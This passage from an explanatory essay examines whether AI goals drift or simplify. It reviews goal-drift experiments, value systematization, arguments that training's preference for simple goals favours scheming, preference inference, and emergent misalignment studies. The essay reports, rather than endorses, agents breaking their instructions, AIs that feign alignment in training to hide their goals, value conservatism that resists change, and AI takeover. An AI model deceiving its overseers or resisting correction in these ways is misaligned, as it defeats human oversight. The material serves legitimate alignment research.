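Arike and colleagues tried to find the cause of the drift by changing the agents' history. Agents drifted much less when the profit phase was replaced with filler of the same length, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When the agents' past replies were replaced with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

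More recent models resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction or failed to recover fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test that began with 32 steps of a temporary goal. Other models often recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old holdings.

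The goals in these experiments were only a sentence or two long, so a short specification does not prevent drift. However, no experiment compared short goals with long ones.

Coding agents can drift from their instructions in ways that reflect the values they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but broke this rule in every run by the ninth task. It rarely drifted from the opposite rule, which favoured security. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed both rules, but Grok dropped a privacy rule more readily than the others when the code contained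 arguments that the data would be useful.

GPT-5 mini's underlying values may not have changed. It may have broken the rule because it already valued security and the comments gave it more reasons to act on that value. This is reassuring if the rule is bad, but anyone who can edit the code could invent a security problem to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction.

Conversation can change a model's stated views too. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after an activity. The models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, or read long texts on politics. The researchers also gave them tasks in which the choice of action implied a view. This table shows how often their answers or actions changed:

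| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

The debate and reading tests used different questions, which may explain part of the difference between their results. A model can also give different answers to the same question by chance, so the smallest changes are hard to interpret. A changed answer isn't always worse, since people also revise their moral views when they hear a good argument. But a developer who has approved a model's answers at the start of a conversation can't assume they will be the same at the end.

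### From many values to fewer and broader ones

The drift in these experiments followed training examples, earlier actions or arguments. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes another kind of change, in which an AI comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

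Ngo's account starts with an AI that can do a wide range of tasks and has learned a mixture of values from whatever earned it reward. People generally approve of some of these values, such as honesty and obedience. They approve of others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, only in certain contexts. The AI may also learn values that people reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy when it isn't. Ngo expects its behaviour to be broadly acceptable at this stage, because drastic acts like seizing power would conflict with many of its values.

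Several things could then push the AI towards simpler values. Training already tends to favour simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps models handle new tasks. If developers reward an AI for accurately explaining its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions that are quick to explain. The AI might also reason about how to resolve a conflict between its values, and further training could then build its conclusion into its weights. (Ngo has since developed the pressure towards simplicity into an argument about compression.)

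The result could be benign. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to see both as parts of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. That broader value could guide it when neither obedience nor its existing moral rules gave a clear answer. But an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all three as parts of gaining power over the world. Each original value could be fairly harmless in a limited setting, but the broader one would give the AI a reason to take over.

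Value conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values and goals, works against systematization. Training changes a network in small steps, which gives its values some stability. Developers may also deliberately make an AI's values harder to change, because an AI whose values often shifted a lot would be unreliable. How far systematization goes depends on how strong conservatism is relative to the pressure towards simplicity.

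The change could be very hard to detect. An AI that once valued honesty for its own sake might keep behaving honestly because honesty helps it gain power. Its behaviour would change only when dishonesty became more useful. Ngo also thinks a new situation might trigger the change, much as a politician might think seriously about how to use power only after winning an election. An audit before deployment would then find nothing wrong because the harmful value would not exist yet.

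### Why the process may not end in a very simple goal

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn as much reward as valuing resources in general. If money is the simpler concept for the AI, the AI might come to value only money.

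Concretization could also remove values that don't fit a new system. Suppose an AI has ten values that each take 100 bits to represent, and a single value of 150 bits replaces nine of them. The total falls from 1,000 bits to 250, so dropping the tenth value would now save 40% of the total instead of 10%. If that value were honesty, the AI would lose it because it didn't fit with the others.

The same process might make an AI safer. If an AI behaves well only to advance a hidden goal, and that goal rarely affects its actions, valuing good behaviour directly may be simpler. Training could then remove the hidden goal because it serves no purpose.

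Some people worry that systematization would end in a goal such as filling the universe with tiny molecular shapes. Ngo gives two reasons to doubt this. First, an AI with ordinary values would find such a goal alien, so even moderate conservatism would make it reluctant to change that much. Second, he expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and data than human brains, so they have less need to simplify.

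He also argues that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an AI already uses. Even a superintelligence would think about the world at many levels, from molecules to people and institutions. "Maximize power" could therefore be about as simple for it as a goal about molecules, and much closer to the values it started with. "Maximize human flourishing" might not be much more complex. This makes the AI less likely to end up valuing molecular shapes, but an AI that maximizes power could be just as dangerous.

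Ngo has similar doubts about an AI that ends up valuing only its own reward. Reward is a simple concept during training, but an AI can't use it to decide what to do once nobody is giving it rewards. He expects further systematization to favour values that apply in more situations.

People may be a misleading guide to how strong this process would be in AIs. People often try to unify their moral views but rarely feel a need to unify their tastes in food. Ngo thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than people do. His account is a hypothesis. The drift experiments don't test it, because they measured whether models changed their answers or followed their instructions, not whether their values became fewer or simpler.

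### How a complex specification could fail like a simple one

If systematization occurs, a complex specification can fail in the way people usually expect a simple one to. Suppose developers train an AI on honesty, kindness, curiosity and dozens of other values, and it comes to value only power. It would then sacrifice anything that did not help it gain power, just as the robot in the earlier theorem drained every attribute its proxy left out. It would lie whenever lying was more useful, so honesty would no longer limit its plans.

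If an AI trained on dozens of good values ended up with a simple goal instead, that would in one respect be worse than giving it a simple objective from the start. Developers who write "maximize power" can read the instruction and see the problem. Here they would have a reassuring document and a record of good behaviour, while the AI's actual goal was hidden in billions of weights.

Detailed values could still help, because conservatism would preserve them. An AI that cares strongly about honesty and human morality would have to give up much more to pursue only power than an AI that mostly values curiosity and resources.

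## Which goals would a preference for simplicity select?

How well an AI's existing values hold up depends partly on how strongly training favours simple goals. This preference matters most when several goals would produce the same behaviour during training, because they would then all earn the same reward.

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk, describes a network that learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. It could classify every training example correctly by colour or by shape. When the colours are swapped, the network turns out to have learned colour every time. Since both rules fit the training examples equally well, the preference for colour must come from the learning process.

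Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divides the problem in a similar way in its 2025 "behavioral selection model". In this model, training strengthens a pattern of thought if it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Implicit priors, which are tendencies that exist before any evidence is considered, also affect which patterns emerge. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model omits how an AI might change its own motives by reflecting on them.

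Hubinger worries most about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal afterwards. Almost any long-term goal, such as collecting stamps or paperclips, gives an AI a reason to do this, so training that favours simple goals could settle on the simplest of them. By contrast, an AI that behaves well because it shares its developers' goal must have that particular goal, however complex it is.

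### Three ways to measure a goal's simplicity

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* calls this "re-writing simplicity", because it involves rewriting the network as, say, a Python program. Like any description length, this measure depends on the language used.

He often prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters (weights) that a network uses to encode the algorithm. This avoids an arbitrary choice of language and counts a resource that is limited. It also suggests why training might favour simplicity, since parameters that one task doesn't need can help earn reward on other tasks.

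Measured in parameters, a simple goal saves little. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts, each as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters. Replacing honesty with a goal that needs only one parameter would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

The simple goal's advantage is smaller than it appears, because a schemer also needs a concept of honesty in order to imitate honest behaviour. The comparison should therefore count only the complexity added by making the model pursue a concept it already has. Researchers often picture this addition as a pointer, an instruction to pursue a concept stored elsewhere in the network.

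Pointers to complex concepts may not be longer than pointers to simple ones. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic of imperfection and impermanence. Wabi-sabi probably takes more parameters to learn, but once a model has learned both concepts, pointing to wabi-sabi as a goal may take no more parameters than pointing to pleasure.

Goals could differ in simplicity if the model stored its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest ones near the top. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure is at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Written in binary, those numbers take 4 bits and 17 bits, so pointing to wabi-sabi takes 13 more bits. But nobody knows whether networks store anything this way, or whether concepts that are easy to represent are also easy to turn into goals.

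Carlsmith also warns against using "simple" to mean just "probable". In this sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it covers more of the suspects. If scheming is simple only in this sense, its simplicity can't be a reason to expect training to favour it, because the argument would be circular.

### What fifty bits are worth

Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, that could serve as goals. It can point to each one with a different string of 50 bits, so an efficient set of pointers needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal that doesn't involve scheming has a pointer of about average length, the simplest scheming goal can save at most about 50 bits. Carlsmith notes that, at one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Freeing 50 parameters seems very unlikely to raise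 the model's reward noticeably.

But a saving of 50 bits can also be enormous. A strict simplicity prior gives each goal a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A goal that is 50 bits shorter then starts out 2⁵⁰ times as likely, which is odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. A weaker prior gives a very different answer:

| Effect of length on a goal's weight | Odds in favour of a goal 50 bits shorter |
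|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 |
| Halves with every 10 bits | 32 to 1 |
| Halves with every 5 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| Halves with every bit | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |

The argument therefore depends much more on the kind of prior that training embodies than on the number of bits.

Which goal is selected also depends on how much evidence opposes the simpler one. Suppose the intended goal always produces the rewarded behaviour, while the simpler goal produces it 99% of the time. Each independent example in which the AI behaves correctly multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by 1/0.99, so about 3,450 examples cancel the simpler goal's 50-bit advantage. If the simpler goal produces the right behaviour only half the time, 50 examples are enough. Training a large model involves far more examples than this, so a simple goal that often led to bad behaviour would lose to the intended goal even under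 a strict prior.

A perfect schemer, however, always behaves as intended in training. Each example therefore multiplies the odds by exactly 1, so training never changes them. A strict simplicity prior is thus most dangerous where behaviour provides no evidence.

If people would tolerate near misses, so that a million goals of average length were all acceptable, those goals together would offset only about 20 of the 50 bits. The odds against them would still be about a billion to one.

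It is unclear whether training embodies anything like a strict prior. Experiments on basic yes-or-no functions suggest that untrained networks lean towards the simpler ones. A theorem called the Levin bound, which seems to offer further support, sets an upper limit on the probability that random weights will implement a given function. This limit halves with each extra bit in the function's shortest description, up to a constant factor, but it doesn't make any particular simple function likely. Carlsmith also encountered an account on which the theorem looks nearly empty, because under any distribution over weights, the more likely functions are easier to encode by referring to that distribution. A researcher who relies on the theorem considers it non-trivial, and Carlsmith leaves the matter open.

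A simplicity prior should work better for beliefs than for goals. Simple theories often turn out to be true, so a learner that favours them will tend to predict well. But goals can't be true or false unless some moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks. An AI might still carry the preference over to its goals, just as some people prefer simple moral theories without believing that morality is a matter of fact.

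### Why the simplest goal may not win

A strong enough preference for simplicity could give an AI a goal unrelated to its training. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for an AI with a detailed picture of the world. If training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the order in which the AI learns things doesn't matter, the AI should end up wanting hydrogen even if its training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. In most stories about scheming, the AI's goal instead has some connection to its training, such as collecting gold things forever.

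Concepts that mattered in training may be easier to turn into goals. People, for example, seem to find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", probably because threats mattered more to their ancestors. But the goal that developers specified and reward also mattered in training, so they would be simpler goals too, which would reduce the advantage of scheming.

A strong preference for simplicity could also weaken the motive for scheming. An AI that wants gold coins might play along with training to keep that goal. If it knows that training will continue to simplify its goal even if it plays along, it has less reason to do so.

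It is also not certain that a schemer is simpler overall. It has to work out what its developers want, decide when to stop cooperating and keep its plan consistent, all of which might take extra parameters. Hubinger replies that this mostly takes computing time, because the schemer can work out the right answer whenever it needs it instead of storing it in its weights. Training that also favoured speed would penalise scheming for this extra computation.

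Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small. This conclusion is reasonable if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters. But under a strict simplicity prior, a small difference in bits would be enough to decide the outcome.

A preference for simplicity poses little risk to developers who want only something simple, such as gold coins or accurate prediction of the next word fragment. Hubinger and others have suggested elsewhere that minimizing errors in this prediction is about as simple as the simplest possible long-term goals. The preference poses a much greater risk to a complex specification, because more of the goals that could replace it are simpler.

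### The argument that intelligence compresses goals

In 2024, Ngo made a different argument, which starts from intelligence instead of training. He meant it as a clear version of ideas he associated with Yudkowsky, and did not say he fully believed it. It has three premises.

- As an AI becomes more intelligent, strong forces push its representations to become highly compressed.
- The simplest goals are decomposable and broad in scope.
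- Because of the first two premises, the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs converge on goals of this kind.

The premise about compression starts from the view that intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels doesn't need to remember every pixel. A scientific law replaces a long table of measurements with a short formula. The success of models that learn by predicting text fits this view, because predicting text well and compressing it well require finding the same patterns.

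A goal is decomposable, in Ngo's sense, if the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Making as many paperclips as possible is a decomposable goal because each paperclip counts separately. Writing a good novel is not, because the value of a chapter depends on the others. Decomposable goals are simpler because they need no description of how the parts interact.

Ngo argues that limiting a goal's scope takes information. "Make paperclips in this room" requires someone to define the room, including whether it covers the doorway or the space behind the wall panels, even though it sounds more modest than "make paperclips everywhere". A boundary taken from physics, such as everything that light leaving Earth could ever reach, avoids most of these questions. Ngo first thought that a goal with no limit would be simpler still, but another researcher pointed out that unbounded goals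 conflict with standard conditions for rational choice, so they may be more complicated than they look.

Together, the premises suggest that AIs' goals will drift towards filling the universe with some small pattern that means nothing to people. Ngo, following Yudkowsky, calls an AI with such a goal a "squiggle-maximizer". Either value systematization or scheming could produce one. Scheming could do so because, if an AI behaves well whatever its goals are, a pressure towards simplicity can keep changing those goals without affecting its behaviour, even if they were good at first.

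Ngo gives the human example of utilitarians who would like to fill the universe with hedonium. They have replaced a complicated set of values with a single thing to produce in bulk, and an AI might do the same with something that nobody else finds appealing. The example makes the result easier to imagine, but few people who call themselves hedonistic utilitarians act as though only pleasure mattered.

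### Where the compression argument is weakest

Ngo found problems with his own account of compression. Highly compressed knowledge can be slow to use. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the basic laws of physics, but deriving every reaction from them would take a chemist far too long. Both people and language models therefore memorize many facts. Ngo gives the example of a park ranger who learns about evolution. The theory explains much of what the ranger has observed about animals, but the ranger still remembers those observations. The ranger now knows more, and that knowledge is better organized.

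He therefore weakened the premise to the claim that intelligence makes representations more systematic, so that an AI could rederive its detailed concepts from a few fundamental ones. The weaker claim is more plausible, but it no longer implies that the AI's mind gets smaller or loses its detailed concepts.

One reader added that intelligent agents also represent things that less intelligent ones don't represent at all. A mouse has no idea of calculus, for example, so a person's idea of it can't be a more compressed version of the mouse's. The same seems true of goals. A dog wants more kinds of things than a single-celled organism does, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. If this pattern continued, a very intelligent AI would describe any given goal more briefly but would have more goals, and more elaborate ones.

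The most important objection is that compressing an AI's concepts need not simplify its goals. Suppose an AI has to choose a number from 1 to 10, and any of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 will satisfy it. Without a concept of evenness, it needs 10 bits to record which numbers are acceptable, one for each number. If it later learns 16 properties of numbers, including evenness, it can specify the same five numbers by naming that property, which takes 4 bits. The description is less than half as long, but the AI still accepts the same numbers. A human value could likewise become easy for an AI to state without losing any of its content.

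Ngo replied that old goals don't always carry over so neatly. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning that it is round, they could keep this goal only by imagining a world with different physics and faked photographs from space, which is very complicated. It would be more natural to replace the goal with a simple one that makes sense on a round Earth, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles.

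He argues that this also happens, less dramatically, to goals that become messy. An agent might care about air while thinking of it as a basic substance. But air is a mixture of about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon, and it isn't clear how far the proportions can vary before the mixture stops being air. The agent might start to care about gases in general instead of deciding every such case.

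The examples show that a goal can change when an agent's concepts change, but not that it will become very simple. Someone who cares about air because people breathe it has a good reason not to start caring about gases in general instead. The even-number and flat-Earth examples are probably each realistic for some values. Concepts such as pain may stay much the same as science improves, while others, perhaps including personal identity, may not.

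Ngo gives two more general reasons to think that a pressure on beliefs would also affect goals. First, the line between beliefs and goals is blurred, because wanting something is often much like believing it would be good. Second, an agent with many conflicting goals needs some way to settle the conflicts, and an agent that optimizes hard will keep running into unusual cases where they arise. Critics can accept both points and still deny that the agent must simplify, since it could settle conflicts with a long list of exceptions, as some moral philosophers do, or leave them unresolved.

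Whether broad, additive goals are simplest depends on the language used to describe them. One reader suggested thinking of an AI as a function from digital inputs to digital outputs. In that language, a goal about how matter is arranged across the universe isn't simple, because the AI would have to infer the arrangement from its inputs. Another reader thought that an advanced AI might describe everything in terms of abstract algorithms. Its simplest goals might then be about mathematical structures, and it would fill the universe with computers instead of squiggles. Without a choice of language, a simplicity prior doesn't determine which of these outcomes is more likely.

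Developers will try to prevent convergence with training examples designed to expose bad goals, tools for examining networks and other methods. Ngo thinks this could well work but wouldn't rely on it. He finds value conservatism a more convincing obstacle, since an AI has reason to resist changes that would make its current goals less likely to be achieved. It might even accept being somewhat less intelligent to keep those goals. Unlike human efforts, this resistance doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more capable.

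Given these objections, the argument provides some reason to expect intelligent AIs to simplify their goals, but little reason to expect them to end up valuing squiggles.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In the discussion of Ngo's argument, Yudkowsky said it doesn't matter much whether the squiggles are small and simple or bigger and more complicated, such as giant mechanical clocks. His point was that they would be worthless even to someone with sympathies broad enough to value many things that humans don't.

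He does expect the objects to be small, because if each one scores one point, an AI gets more points by making each as small as it can be while still counting. The matter needed for a thousand objects of a million atoms each could instead make a million objects of a thousand atoms each. This holds even if the rule for what counts as an object is thousands of pages long, so maximizing a count can produce small objects whether or not the AI's goal is simple.

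When Ngo asked how likely squiggles were, Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on them. He said he had never considered the question before, and claimed only that the figure didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude.

He also said he wouldn't be shocked if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce internal preferences much faster than evolution and human learning do, and some of those preferences might survive the AI's reflection, though he thought they were much less likely to survive than to appear. Alternatively, detailed noise might enter the AI's first attempt at reflection and then become fixed.

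These replies separate the claim that AIs will have simple goals from the claim that they will have disastrous ones. People often conflate the two, but one can reject the first and still accept the second. Without the prediction of simple goals, Yudkowsky's wider argument rests on the claim that value is fragile and on his expectation that training will produce goals far from the intended ones. Evidence that AIs acquire complex goals would therefore not be reassuring by itself, because an AI with ten thousand strange preferences could leave people with as little as an AI that wanted only paperclips.

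### Inferring values from behaviour

A preference for simplicity can also guide an AI that is trying to find out what people want. People's behaviour is consistent with many different values, and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that this preference isn't enough to infer what people want.

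They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R says how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the best case, in which the observer knows π perfectly and can predict everything the person will do. Even then, the observer can't tell which part of the behaviour comes from values and which from mistakes.

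Suppose someone always eats salad at lunch and cake at dinner. Each row in this table fits that behaviour exactly, but an AI that acted on it would do something different:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What the AI would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy food | Well at lunch, badly when tired at dinner | Salad, then salad |
| Salad at lunch and cake at dinner | Perfectly | Salad, then cake |
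| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything |
| To avoid whatever they in fact eat | As badly as possible | Cake, then salad |
| Unhealthy food | Badly at lunch, well at dinner | Cake, then cake |

Many people would find the explanation about healthy food the most natural. Mindermann and Armstrong call the explanation with perfect choices degenerate. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and it assumes a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The planner therefore reproduces the person's actual behaviour. The same method works for anyone, so it would also imply that a gambler who lost his house got exactly what he wanted.

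Without some assumption about how rational people are, any values fit any behaviour. An AI that doesn't know the right values also can't protect itself by being cautious, because whatever it does, there is some possible set of values by which its loss is at least half the maximum.

A simplicity prior doesn't rule out degenerate explanations of a person's behaviour, because they are barely longer than the shortest explanation. Suppose the shortest program that states any planner and reward fitting the behaviour takes a million bits. Another 100 bits of code can run that program, read off the behaviour and give a reward of 1 for each action that matches. This degenerate explanation therefore takes at most 1,000,100 bits. If the natural explanation takes 1,010,000 bits, a strict simplicity prior favours the degenerate one by at least 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ to 1. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because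 both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but haven't proved, that the natural explanation is longer. They argue that it has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Almost everyone calls that a bias, but paying more for better chocolate isn't one. Nothing in the behaviour itself distinguishes the two, and people's judgments about what is rational vary with culture, the individual and even the order of the questions. In a later talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational".

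One critic objected that the argument would also rule out ordinary physics. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The critic added that the natural explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, since the behaviour comes from a brain that has something like desires and biases. In that case, the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer than the natural one.

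This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't deal with the last row of the table. Reversing both the values and the planner leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. Stating the two reversals takes only a few bits, so the reversed explanation is always about as simple as the original. In physics, two theories that differ only by a double negative make the same predictions, so a scientist can use either one. But the AI will separate the values from the planner and act on the values alone, so if it adopts the reversed explanation, it will do the opposite of what the person wants.

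Armstrong also replied that a couple of bits of information would exclude the degenerate explanations, so they aren't the main problem. Others nearly as bad would then take their place, and excluding those would take more information. A designer who excluded them all would more or less have written down the right answer by hand.

The missing information has to come from what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about when somebody is acting against their own interests. The hope is that a few such assumptions would be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data.

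Reward models already rely on an assumption of this kind. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people who compare answers make random errors but no systematic ones. If they consistently overrate confident answers, the reward model will treat confidence as something people value. Using a larger model and more comparisons would only make it reproduce this bias more accurately.

### A short pointer to a complex concept

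A developer might try to combine the advantages of simple and complex specifications by pointing an AI at a concept it has already learned, such as "what people value". Carlsmith estimates that such a pointer might take about 50 bits, far fewer than a list of everything people care about.

A pointer can fail the way a simple objective does, by picking out something that usually accompanies the intended target. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is short and nearly always works, but a duckling that hatches in front of a farmer will follow the farmer. Learning more about ducks won't help, because it was never aiming at its mother. An AI might similarly aim at whatever a particular person says, or at whatever the head of the company wants.

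Many concepts lie close to "what people value", including what they say they value, what they approve of and what they would choose if asked. If eight such concepts fit the training data equally well, picking the right one takes 3 more bits. A preference for simplicity doesn't provide those bits, because the right concept may not have the shortest pointer. Developers can design situations that separate the candidates they have thought of, but not the others. Hubinger believes that getting the pointer exactly right would take training a long time. He thinks it may be easier for training to turn an AI's existing goal into a long-term one, since an AI that schemes to achieve that goal has a motive to use everything it knows about what its developers want.

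Even a correct pointer leads to a concept that the model learned from data. An AI that maximizes this concept will search for cases where the concept is wrong, as it would with a reward model. Even if the pointer stays the same, the concept may change as the AI learns, as people's concept of air did when they discovered that air is a mixture of gases.

If a pointer picks out the right thing, the AI's goal can improve as the AI understands people better, whereas a fixed list keeps its original mistakes. But the outcome then depends on the few bits that determine what the pointer picks out. An AI that aims at people's approval instead of what they value would use better knowledge of them to become more persuasive rather than to serve them better.

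## What does training's preference for simple solutions produce in present models?

A language model's training examples may fit more than one lesson, as they did for the network that could sort objects by colour or by shape. Suppose every example is a piece of bad medical advice. The model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to behave badly in general, and either lesson would produce much the same answers to medical questions. The medical lesson looks like the smaller change, so it seems natural to expect the model to learn that one.

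In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that models can learn the broad lesson instead. They trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts failed to predict this result in a preregistered survey, which is a reason to be cautious about theoretical arguments over which goals are simplest for models to learn.

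### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow lesson

Soligo and colleagues built new datasets that produced the effect more reliably than insecure code had. For a topic such as medicine, GPT-4o listed subtopics, wrote harmless questions about each, and answered every question twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error. The team trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the flawed answers, then asked each model eight open-ended questions many times and used another language model to rate the replies. Every model became broadly misaligned. Some replies included claims that men are leaders whom women must support, or that AIs are superior to people.

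In an early round of this work, training one model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice led it to give misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time and bad medical advice about 60% of the time.

The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train the model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned. They tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Reducing that share to about a twelfth removed the broad misalignment, but the model then hardly learned to give bad medical advice either, doing so less than 5% of the time.

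What worked was a direct penalty on changes outside medicine. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another field, such as finance. Training then minimized

loss = error in predicting the bad medical answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model on the other subjects

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution therefore exists, and the model can learn it, but ordinary training doesn't choose it.

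A weaker penalty could produce a model that only looked narrow. It gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the researchers scaled up the change that training had made to its weights. The model had learned the broad solution, but at a strength just below what the test could detect.

### Why the general solution wins

In this experiment, the general solution was no shorter to write down than the narrow one. The team could produce either with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the list has 5,120 numbers whether the misbehaviour is narrow or general. The team compared the two solutions in other ways.

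One measure was efficiency, or how well a solution fits the training examples for a given size of change. Size is measured by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the change. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller norm, and its loss was still lower when the researchers scaled each solution to its own best size.

They measured stability by replacing part of a solution x with random noise y at right angles to it:

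x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

With ε = 0.6, for example, the result keeps 80% of the original solution and adds noise at 60% strength. The narrow solution's loss rose faster than the general solution's at every noise level. For a change of the same size, the general solution also affected the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text more.

The team then took a model that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training it on the same medical examples. The model shifted to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. The examples covered only medicine, so the tendency towards general misbehaviour came from the model and the training process.

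A generally malicious model predicts bad medical advice better than one that is malicious only on medical questions. One explanation the researchers offered is that the narrow model has to check whether a question is medical, and training penalizes it heavily when the check fails. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when it recognizes a medical question but 0.01 in the 5% of cases it misses, while the general model always gives it 0.8. The narrow model's average probability is higher (0.86), but training minimizes the average of −ln(probability), so it favors the general model, which scores 0.22 to the narrow model's 0.33.

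One reader doubted this, because language models are very good at telling when a question is medical. Another pointed to how the team made the data. GPT-4o wrote the bad answers from a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and that instruction may be easier for a model to learn than a conditional rule. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

### A small change to a rich character

The general solution is simple only as a change to an existing model. Soligo and colleagues extracted the direction of misalignment from models they had trained on different datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports. The directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 would mean identical. Removing one model's direction from another model's activity made the second model behave well again. The three kinds of training seem to have made much the same adjustment.

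But 5,120 numbers can't contain everything a model needs to sound like a sexist, a corrupt doctor and an AI that wants to rule humans. The model learned all of that from human writing, and the adjustment only brings it out. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before any harmful training, and could use it to predict how misaligned the answers to particular questions would later be.

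This resembles the short pointer to a complex concept, but theorists usually imagine an AI that pursues what the pointer refers to as far as it can. These models instead acquired a disposition to answer questions like a stereotypical villain, and nothing in the tests required them to search for the most harmful outcome. The theorems about maximizing a slightly wrong proxy therefore don't apply directly. Soligo and colleagues are not very concerned about emergent misalignment, because it is obvious and involves neither deception nor independent action. They worry more about other broad lessons that nobody has noticed.

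The experiments give some support to Ngo's claim that limits take extra information to specify. "Only in medicine" is an added condition, much like "only in this room", and training dropped it. However, a trait that appears in every kind of conversation is very different from a goal that covers the whole universe.

It is unclear how general the finding is. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules to find a better-behaved solution, but no strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests the preference for the broad lesson is hard to avoid. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a more fragile effect. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned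 again.

Soligo and colleagues also admit that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't used them to predict how a new model would generalize. There is fairly good evidence that when a model is fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, a broad solution is often easier to learn than a narrow one. This is much weaker evidence about whether training selects simple long-term goals, because no such goal was available to select.

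### Consistent and inconsistent failures

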